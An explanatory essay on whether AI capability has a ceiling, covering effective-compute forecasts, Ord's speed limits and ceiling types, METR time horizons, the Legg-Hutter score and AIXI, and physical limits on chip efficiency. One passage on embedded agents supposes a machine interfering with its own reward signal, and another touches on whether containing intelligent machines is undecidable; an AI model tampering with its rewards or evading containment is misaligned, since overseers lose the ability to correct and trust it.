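# Whether AI intelligence has a ceiling, and how AI's inputs differ from those of nuclear weapons

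## What an intelligence ceiling and an AI input are

An intelligence ceiling is a level of capability that AI systems cannot pass, whatever the cause. Developers make an AI model from three inputs: compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run it), data, and algorithms. One question about the future of AI is whether anything in mathematics, physics, the tasks themselves or the supply of inputs would stop machine intelligence near human level or not far above it. Another is whether governments can control AI through its inputs, as they have controlled nuclear weapons through fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction.

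The height of any ceiling on AI capability affects how much an advantage in inputs matters. If capability levels off a little above human level, a country short of chips may trail for some years and then catch up, because the leaders can't advance any further. A larger stock of inputs can give a country a lead that keeps widening if capability levels off far higher. A shortage of inputs is also one possible cause of a ceiling.

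The statistician I. J. Good made an early argument that machines would not stop at human level. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument supports a step beyond human level, but it doesn't establish where a ceiling lies or, therefore, how many more steps would follow. AI researchers who met at Asilomar, California, later drew up the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The nineteenth principle states that, since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". For *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017)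 asked several researchers about this principle. Roman Yampolskiy compared it to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case by default. Dan Weld agreed with it as a scientist but disliked the hint that superhuman AI was close, which he thought distracted from job loss and terrorists' use of AI. Conn interprets the principle as meaning that it is safer to assume no upper limits, but its wording cautions as much against assuming that there is no ceiling as against assuming a low one.

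### Two meanings of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, looked for what dozens of existing definitions had in common and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." On this view intelligence is capability across tasks. (Their formal version, the Legg-Hutter score, averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simple tasks more weight.)

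Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that skill at tasks is only the output of intelligence. A developer can make a system highly skilled at almost anything by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice, and the system may still fail as soon as the task changes. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given its starting knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. Intelligence in this sense is capability per unit of input, so if two systems have the same starting knowledge and practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

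The definitions conflict. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter considered adding limits on resources to their definition and rejected the idea as "either superfluous, or wrong". By their definition, a program that needs a warehouse of chips to reach a given standard is as intelligent as one that reaches it on a phone, while by Chollet's it may be far less intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a short dialogue about Chollet's proposal, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence.

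The choice matters for ceilings because capability across tasks and capability per unit of input can stop rising at different times. Once someone has found the best possible learning algorithm, capability per unit of input cannot rise further, but ten times the compute may still produce a more capable system. Engineers can also keep reducing the inputs needed for a given level of performance long after performance itself has stopped rising. The dispute over whether AI will stop near human level is mainly about capability across tasks.

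"Human level" and "superintelligence" are rough marks on that scale. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), places human level at roughly what a median person can do on most cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligent under the report's definition, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually every task, when the experts work for ten years with the technology of 2010, and must do it at least ten times faster. The report limits the experts' technology because they could otherwise build a superintelligence first and have it do the task.

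### Counting the inputs

Engineers count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. The numbers are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁶ FLOP is one order of magnitude more than 10²⁵. Data are the text, images and records of interaction that a model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, including the model's design and its training procedure.

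The less compute an algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance, the higher its algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If this year's methods need a third of the compute last year's did, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year ago.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. They round the product, 11.25, down to 10, which gives one order of magnitude a year, or ten over a decade if all the trends last. They also cite an estimate of sixfold a year for algorithmic efficiency, which would raise the product to 22.5 and the growth over a decade to about 13.5 orders of magnitude. The disagreement over this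 one factor therefore changes the ten-year forecast more than a thousandfold.

Effective compute does not include data, so a forecast of it does not show whether data will run short. Effective compute also does not translate directly into capability. If each equal step in capability requires ten times as much effective compute as the one before, exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear progress. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can yet say which of these relationships, or what mixture of them, will hold.

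### The ceiling as an asymptote

In mathematical terms a ceiling is a horizontal asymptote, a height that a curve approaches and never crosses. The standard example is the logistic equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses for AI:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is capability, t is time, k is the growth rate and K is the height of the ceiling. The term kA on its own gives exponential growth. Subtracting kA²/K reduces that growth by a fraction A/K. The reduction is a tenth at a tenth of the ceiling and half at half the ceiling, and at the ceiling growth stops.

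Suppose capability starts at 1 and at first doubles every year (k = 0.693). The table compares growth with a ceiling of 1,000, a ceiling of 100,000, and no ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling at 1,000 | Ceiling at 100,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 24,700 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 999 | 91,300 | 1,048,576 |

In year 5, observable capability differs by only 3% between the two curves, although their ceilings are a hundredfold apart. By year 10 it differs by a factor of two, but by then the lower curve is already halfway to its ceiling. Past growth is therefore weak evidence of where growth will end. For this reason METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, declines to fit logistic curves to its own data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no sign of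 a slowdown so far, and adds that when only the early part of the curve is available, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

Diminishing returns alone do not make a ceiling. If capability A grows at the rate dA/dt = k/A, each gain slows the next, and capability grows as the square root of time. Going from 10 to 100 then takes about a hundred times as long as reaching 10 took, but capability still passes every level eventually. Ord points out that the usual economic models of research also work this way, with ideas getting harder to find but progress never halting. A ceiling requires something that brings growth to zero at a finite level. This could happen because a system has no room left for improvement, or because it breaks down under its own size and complexity well before it reaches any optimum.

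### Limits on speed

A limit on how fast capability can rise differs from a limit on how high it can rise. Ord finds the clearest source of a speed limit in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. He calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. It ranges from decades for designing a successor to the machines that print today's finest chips, to months for improving the main phase of a model's training, to seconds for rewriting the scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools.

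A toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how the generation time affects growth. In the model, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed in the model becomes infinite. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need that long. The process reaches this minimum after three and a half years and from then on doubles four times a year. Speed then grows sixteenfold each year, which is very fast but never infinite. The three-month minimum does not stop capability from passing any given level.

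Ord thinks it plausible that AI progress would reach a speed limit first and a ceiling later. Growth would speed up as AI replaced human researchers, become a fast exponential once the time between AI generations could shrink no further, and flatten only as capability neared its ceiling. Because the speed limit can arrive long before the ceiling, the end of acceleration would reveal little about how high the ceiling is. A low speed limit would not make the process safe either, because even if AI made research only ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

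### Six things that could set a ceiling

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, which differ in how permanent they are. The limits of intelligence itself are the most fundamental. Even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn what it could not deduce, would fail to predict some chaotic systems, and would lose a sufficiently unfair game. For example, a perfect chess player with only a king loses to anyone who has a queen and knows the standard checkmate.

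There may also be limits to how much intelligence a given amount of resources can produce. Even with the best possible hardware and algorithms, a system confined to the solar system could use only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding to others would be slow. If some level of intelligence requires a galaxy's worth of resources, no system will reach it for a very long time.

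The hardware paradigm could set a lower ceiling, since the best possible silicon chip may do far less calculation than physics allows for the same energy. The algorithmic paradigm could too, because the best possible neural network may do much less with its compute than some other kind of program would. Ord has doubts about present methods, for example, because much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically, such as sums or code. Where no such check exists, as with the quality of an essay, performance may level off however much compute developers add.

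Training data can impose a limit too, because much of what people know is never recorded. A baker's feel for when the dough is ready, for example, is hard to put into words. Finally, self-improvement can stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that began it. A model that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold while its weights stay fixed will probably make some gains and then stop improving.

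Ord's list shows that a ceiling on one technology need not be a ceiling on AI. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the present stock of data hold only until somebody finds a replacement, but no invention can remove the limits of intelligence itself. Those three replaceable limits are also limits on the three inputs, which connects the question of ceilings to the question of control. Ord attaches no heights or probabilities to the ceilings, so the list alone does not show whether any of them is near human level. He adds that two intelligence explosions starting from different systems might end at different heights, and that forecasters would be mistaken to assume either would produce an all-knowing, perfectly rational machine.

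### Ceilings that come from the scale

Some apparent ceilings and explosions in intelligence result only from the choice of scale. In chess, for example, the Elo system assumes that each player has a strength, and that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, ignoring draws. If a chess program gains 40 points every year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 26% a year. Both descriptions are correct, and Ord notes that it is unclear whether either is more natural.

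Taking a logarithm changes the shape of a curve but cannot create a ceiling, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound. A scale creates a ceiling when it compresses an endless range into a finite one, as percentages can. Ord's example is reliability. Engineers often record the mean time between failures, which has no upper limit, while the share of tasks done correctly stops at 100%. If a system makes mistakes at random, on average once every 10 hours, it completes a one-hour task without error 90.5% of the time. At one mistake every 100 hours the figure is 99.0%, and at one every 1,000 hours it is 99.9%. Over that range, the mean time between failures grows a hundredfold, while the success rate rises by less than 10 percentage points and ends with almost no room to improve.

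The better scale depends on the work. For a one-hour job, the last of those improvements hardly matters. For a 1,000-hour project in which any mistake means failure, it raises the chance of success from about 1 in 22,000 to 37%. A benchmark scored in percentages therefore flattens near the top even if the systems keep improving.

Some critics doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea because there is no agreed scale for intelligence. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity but argues that this does not settle the question, since animal intelligence is not a single quantity either and people still far outdo chimpanzees. The reply is sound when one system beats another at nearly every task, because ranking them then requires no common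 scale. It does not help with the harder questions of how much better the stronger system is or whether progress is slowing down.

### Reading METR's time horizons

This issue is pressing for METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress. METR records how long skilled professionals need for each of 228 tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI system on the tasks, fits a falling S-shaped curve to the system's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. These horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019.

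However, the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily at other lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A modest improvement that takes a system across the 2-to-30-minute range will look like a large one. Their model predicts results on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's approach does, and they do not contest the exponential trend.

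The estimated horizon depends even more on how it is defined than on the scale used to measure it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, defines it as the task length at which the success curve of Claude Opus 4.5 meets the curve for people, who also fail more often on long tasks. The figure in the title is more than 800,000 years. If properly motivated professionals would do about twice as well on the longest tasks as those METR hired, the same method gives 35.9 minutes. That assumption moves the estimated date at which AI reaches human level only from early to late 2026, so the estimated level is far more sensitive to it than the trend is.

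The test itself has a ceiling. METR calls horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few long tasks, so any flattening beyond that point could come from the suite alone. Faulty tasks also limit measurement at high reliability. If 2% of the tasks are faulty, no system can score above 98%, and METR notes that the estimated horizon at 99% reliability would then be zero for every model.

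The horizon can also go to infinity while capability stays finite. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reason that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, with a success rate of at least 50%, has an infinite 50% horizon by definition. If anybody builds such a system, the horizon must rise towards infinity as that date approaches, even if the system is no better than the experts. Ord takes an infinite horizon to mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. The definition requires only 50% success, but perfect reliability follows if mistakes accumulate as tasks get longer. Even a system that was perfectly reliable on those tasks might lack abilities that the test leaves out, such as learning continually on the job or learning from few examples, and another system might solve much harder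 problems of the same kind with much less compute.

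## The mathematical upper bound on intelligence

A test with a fixed list of tasks, like METR's, stops being informative once systems have mastered the list. The Legg-Hutter score avoids this problem by covering every task that a computer program could simulate. Because it still has a maximum, it gives the clearest mathematical sense in which intelligence has a ceiling.

### The Legg-Hutter score

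In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. Because the environment determines the rewards, it also fixes the goal. The score is:

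Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ (upsilon) is the score, and π (pi) is the agent, meaning the rule by which it picks each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a program can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
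- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is best. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer is marked wrong on intelligence tests.

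As a toy example, suppose only three environments exist. One rewards the agent for always pressing the same button, another for alternating between two buttons, and the third for winning at chess. The complexities and expected rewards below are invented, and real chess would take far more than 10 bits to describe.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Random agent | Simple learner | Chess specialist | Perfect agent |
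|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternate buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | | | 0.188 | 0.338 | 0.001 | 0.376 |

The specialist scores lowest, below an agent that presses buttons at random, because it has no general ability. The simple learner scores almost as high as the perfect agent even though it cannot play chess, and learning to play chess perfectly would raise its score by only 0.001.

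The maximum score implies little by itself because it is partly a product of the scale, like the 100% at the top of a benchmark. Rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, and so do the weights on the environments, so no score can exceed 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, add that no agent reaches exactly 1, since some environments give no reward whatever the agent does.

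### How AIXI reaches the maximum

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, builds by combining a theory of prediction with a theory of decision. It works in three steps:

1. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each observation it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observation, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
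3. For each possible action it works out the total future reward to expect if it goes on choosing as well as it can, averaged over all hypotheses by weight. It takes the best action, observes the result and returns to step 2.

The coin game shows how AIXI updates its beliefs. Suppose the only two hypotheses are that both coins are fair (3 bits) and that both have heads on each side (6 bits). The fair hypothesis starts with eight times the weight of the other. Guessing "one head" then wins with probability 44% and "two heads" with 33%, so AIXI guesses one. If two heads come up, which has a probability of a quarter with fair coins, the ratio falls from 8:1 to 2:1. "Two heads" now wins with probability 50% and "one head" with 33%, so AIXI switches its guess. After three rounds of two heads in total, the trick coins are eight times as likely as the fair ones.

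Planning matters when actions have delayed effects. *Universal Intelligence* describes a playground slide where an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, none for climbing and a much larger one for sliding down. An agent that looks only one turn ahead always rests. Once AIXI has learned how the slide works, it climbs, because climbing and then sliding brings more than five times the reward of resting twice.

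AIXI has the highest score almost by definition, since it maximises the same weighted average that the score measures. This does not make it the best agent in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A "yes" wins the note, but he shoots anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. An intelligent player has learned to say "yes" by then and dies, while a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say "no" and live. Similarly, Genewein and colleagues point out that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is sure to win only as the set broadens towards all computable tasks, and only if both have learned from the same data.

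Chollet's definition of intelligence includes how much a system can learn from a given amount of data, and the theory limits this too. No algorithm makes fewer mistakes on average over all computable environments than Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI. On a sequence that follows a fixed rule, Solomonoff induction's total number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the rule's complexity, however long the sequence runs.

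### Why nobody can build AIXI

No program can calculate K(μ) for every environment. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require trying all the shorter ones, but some of them run forever and no general method identifies which. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can even approach AIXI's choices by giving provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one. One obstacle is that two actions may be equally good, and no program can reliably detect an exact tie.

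An agent that accepts a small margin of error avoids this obstacle. Leike and Hutter construct a version whose choices fall short of the best by no more than a chosen margin. A program can approach this version in this way, but nobody can tell when it has run for long enough. They also prove in *Bad Universal Priors* that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their proof stores AIXI's first moves in an enormous table and ignores the later ones, which have little effect because their version of the score discounts distant rewards. The proof gives no way to fill in the table, although it exists.

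With limited computing power, the computation takes prohibitively long. Hutter defines a bounded agent, AIXItl, that outperforms any other agent whose program is at most l bits long and takes at most t steps. Its computing time grows as t × 2^l, so each extra bit of program length doubles the computing time, and ten times the compute allows about 3.3 more bits. At the rate Genewein and colleagues assume, effective compute would grow by ten orders of magnitude in a decade, which would allow 33 more bits, or about four characters of text.

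Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, considers this kind of search using all the computation the universe has ever performed, an estimated 10^120 operations at most. That would guarantee finding a pattern only if its complexity were below about 400 bits, or 50 characters. But this limit applies to a search that starts with no knowledge. Özkural concludes that systems must learn incrementally, using what they already know to shorten the next search.

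Practical AI systems also avoid blind search. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute force fails even in chess, and that progress has come from better ways of narrowing the search. They also suggest that training a large model to predict internet text is a rough but computationally feasible approximation of how AIXI predicts. This gives some reason to think that present methods could go far beyond human level, though they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

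### Whether the score measures the right thing

The weights depend on the choice of reference machine. Any general-purpose machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter expected the choice among simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. But a constant of just 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million, and Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of machine can completely ruin AIXI's performance.

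Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives one hypothesis a very large starting weight. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain routine, but any departure brings zero reward forever. AIXI then keeps to the routine unless it expects almost no reward from it, so it never discovers that the hypothesis is false. Measured on an ordinary reference machine, this AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

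One reply is that such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. But a natural machine is hard to define. Requiring short translators to and from a standard machine doesn't solve this, because someone must still choose the standard. Özkural proposes using the laws of physics as the reference machine, which would settle the choice but tie the score to this universe.

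Another response is to change the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can prevent this kind of failure. The agent could, for example, act for a while as if one randomly drawn hypothesis were true. This helps it escape a bad starting point, but the ranking of agents still depends on the machine. Exploration can also be dangerous. Leike and Hutter point out that one such agent must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful.

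Performance across all computable worlds may also be the wrong measure of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports a definition based on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, there is no reason to give simpler worlds more weight, and so no reason to treat AIXI as the ideal. Others may object that most computable worlds are of no interest to anyone. Genewein and colleagues consider counting only tasks of present or future human interest, but warn that a strict limit of this kind would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

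These objections affect which agent scores highest and how the others rank, but the score still has a ceiling under any fixed set of weights that add up to 1, as long as rewards are bounded.

A deeper problem is that AIXI cannot model a world that contains itself. It considers only computable environments, and since AIXI is not computable, none of them can include it or another agent like it. A real machine is part of its surroundings, where it can damage itself, encounter similar agents or interfere with its own reward signal. Legg and Hutter concede that their framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to agents that reason about worlds containing themselves and other universal agents. But the original theorems describe an agent outside its environment, so they are a weak guide to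 what a machine inside one could achieve.

### Other formal limits

Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They list physical limits, such as the energy computation needs and the finite precision of measurement, and several limits from logic and computer science.

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that no future machine will escape this limit. Any machine is a physical system, a quantum computer could simulate any physical system known today, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though far more slowly. A more intelligent machine may therefore calculate faster, but it still couldn't solve problems that are uncomputable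 for an ordinary computer.

The theorem does not rule out solving particular cases. Anyone can easily prove that a program that prints one word and ends will stop, and a more capable mathematician can settle harder cases. Fox similarly questions some researchers' argument that controlling intelligent machines is impossible in general because it would require solving the halting problem. He finds that the standard theorem for extending undecidability to other properties of programs does not automatically cover traits such as being safely contained.

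Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. Neither a machine nor a person restricted to such axioms could prove every truth about whole numbers. Both could adopt stronger axioms, but these would leave other truths unprovable.

Gödel's theorem or the halting problem would keep machines below human level only if people had some ability that no computer can reproduce. Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on uncomputable physics. Legg and Hutter's answer to such doubts is that no known physical law is uncomputable. They add that even if one were found, an agent that did well across computable worlds would probably still do well in ours.

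Complexity theory is the study of how long calculations take. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no algorithm can quickly solve every large case of the hardest problems in NP, whoever or whatever designs it.

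But this limit applies to exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest round trip through many towns is one of these hard problems, and even 20 towns allow about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. Yet on an ordinary map, a fast algorithm known since the 1970s always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest one, and other methods usually do much better. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often perform well with far less compute than the worst case requires. People have no fast exact method for such problems either, so the limit gives them no advantage over machines.

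Even the worst-case limits are partly conjecture. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that were produced with AI. A valid refutation would mean that some hard problems take less time than the hypothesis implies. P and NP could still differ, because the hypothesis is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. A candidate refutation is weak evidence until mathematicians have checked it.

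The No Free Lunch theorems show that every algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, which seems to cast doubt on the idea of general intelligence. For example, if all eight three-digit sequences of 0s and 1s are equally likely, the third digit is 0 half the time whatever the first two are, so no method of predicting it beats guessing.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to their score, because it gives environments unequal weights. The reply also works beyond their score, because in a world where every continuation was equally likely, experience would be useless to people too, and human intelligence shows that the real world isn't like that. Legg and Hutter accept that some more general theorem might limit computable agents, but in 2007 they knew of none.

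### Where people stand on the scale

No theorem gives humans a special position. In the formula, a person is another agent π, whose score nobody has calculated. Legg and Hutter suspect that the human score may not be high even compared with those of some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input. A low human score would not prove that another agent could do much better than people at the tasks they care about, since most of the shortfall might come from environments that nobody will ever encounter.

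The choice of reference machine doesn't support a low ceiling either. If human behaviour is computable, some reference machine ranks people near the top, but another ranks an agent that does nothing near the top. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human level, at least when many systems work together, but they base this judgement partly on the advantages of digital hardware. The mathematics shows that a highest score exists and that no computable agent can reach it. Any reason to place the ceiling on AI capability near human level has to come from physics, the tasks themselves or the supply of inputs.

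## Physical limits on computation and how far away they are

Physics sets a minimum on the heat a computer gives off, and maximums on how fast matter can change state, how much information fits in a space and how quickly signals travel. All these limits have known values, so present machines can be compared with them.

### Heat, speed, storage and distance

Landauer's limit concerns heat. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states of its memory (0 or 1) become one, and by the second law of thermodynamics disorder must increase somewhere else to compensate. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out in 1961 the least heat this can release:

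E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 K, the product is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Ordinary arithmetic routinely erases bits. When a computer replaces 4 and 5 with their sum, 9, the inputs can't be recovered from the result, because 2 and 7 also add up to 9.

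Physicists first measured this tiny amount of heat in 2012. Only very slow erasure reaches the minimum, and faster erasure releases more heat. Cooling the computer does not help on Earth. The minimum is a hundred times lower at 3 K than at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K, which cancels the saving exactly.

Bremermann's limit is the highest speed at which a given mass can compute. In quantum mechanics a system with more energy can change state faster, and mass is a form of energy. The limit is the speed of light squared divided by Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram.

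The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a sphere of a given size and energy can hold. For one kilogram of matter in a sphere of 10 cm radius, the bound is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. A terabyte of computer memory is about 8 × 10¹² bits.

Signals cannot travel faster than light. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that light travels only 16 cm in one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI. A signal sent along the Earth's surface to the far side takes at least 67 milliseconds. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) compares this kind of delay with the human brain's response time of about 100 milliseconds, which depends on the brain's size and the speed of its nerve signals. A machine spread over a large distance cannot react as a single unit faster than its parts can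 exchange messages. Copies of the machine placed in advance at different locations could react locally, but they would still have to exchange messages to agree on joint decisions.

Heat and signal delay are the only physical limits likely to constrain computers in practice. Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound are roughly 30 orders of magnitude or more beyond present machines, and heat would stop a conventional computer long before it reached either. One kilogram of matter erasing bits at Bremermann's limit at room temperature would give off about 4 × 10²⁹ watts, a thousand times the power of the sun. Signal delay limits how fast one large system can run, but not how much work many separate systems can do in parallel.

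### Room for better chips

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much further effective compute could grow through better chips, more chips and better software. The note, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, leaves aside human obstacles such as regulation.

For chips, the calculation has four steps:

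1. In early 2025 a good chip performed about 10¹³ FLOP per joule.
2. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule.
3. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it loses 8 bits. Intermediate steps lose a few more, which makes about 10 erasures per FLOP.
4. The limit is therefore about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, or 3 million times the 2025 level. This is 6.5 orders of magnitude, which the authors round down to 6 in their totals.

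The result depends only slightly on the number of erasures. Takahashi estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers erases between N bits and a more realistic N log N, or 8 to 24 bits for 8-bit numbers. With 24 erasures, the room for improvement falls from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 6.2. Reliability matters more, because Ho and colleagues estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum energy to keep random heat from flipping it too often. Both corrections together leave about 4 to 5.5 orders of magnitude for a reliable conventional chip.

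Present technology has much less room to improve. Nearly all of today's chips use a silicon design called CMOS, and Ho and colleagues estimate its efficiency limit by adding up the energy used in a single 4-bit operation. Most of this energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them. The researchers assume a highly optimised chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors per operation, at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules each. The wires would run at 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. Drawing values at random from these and similar ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

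The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, while Ho and colleagues' limit is for 4-bit numbers. Multiplying numbers four times as long takes roughly sixteen times as much circuitry, so they divide their limit by 16 to make the two comparable. This gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. (By the same rule, 8-bit operations need a quarter of the energy of 16-bit ones, which brings the H100 fairly close to the 10¹³ that Davidson and colleagues start from.) One standard deviation is a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If chipmakers never move beyond CMOS, the 6 orders of magnitude of possible improvement in chip technology shrink to about 2.

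Energy efficiency also limits how cheap compute can become. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Even if the chips were free, compute would cost only 11 times less. With free chips and the full 207-fold gain in efficiency, it would cost about 2,300 times less. After that, only cheaper energy could lower the price.

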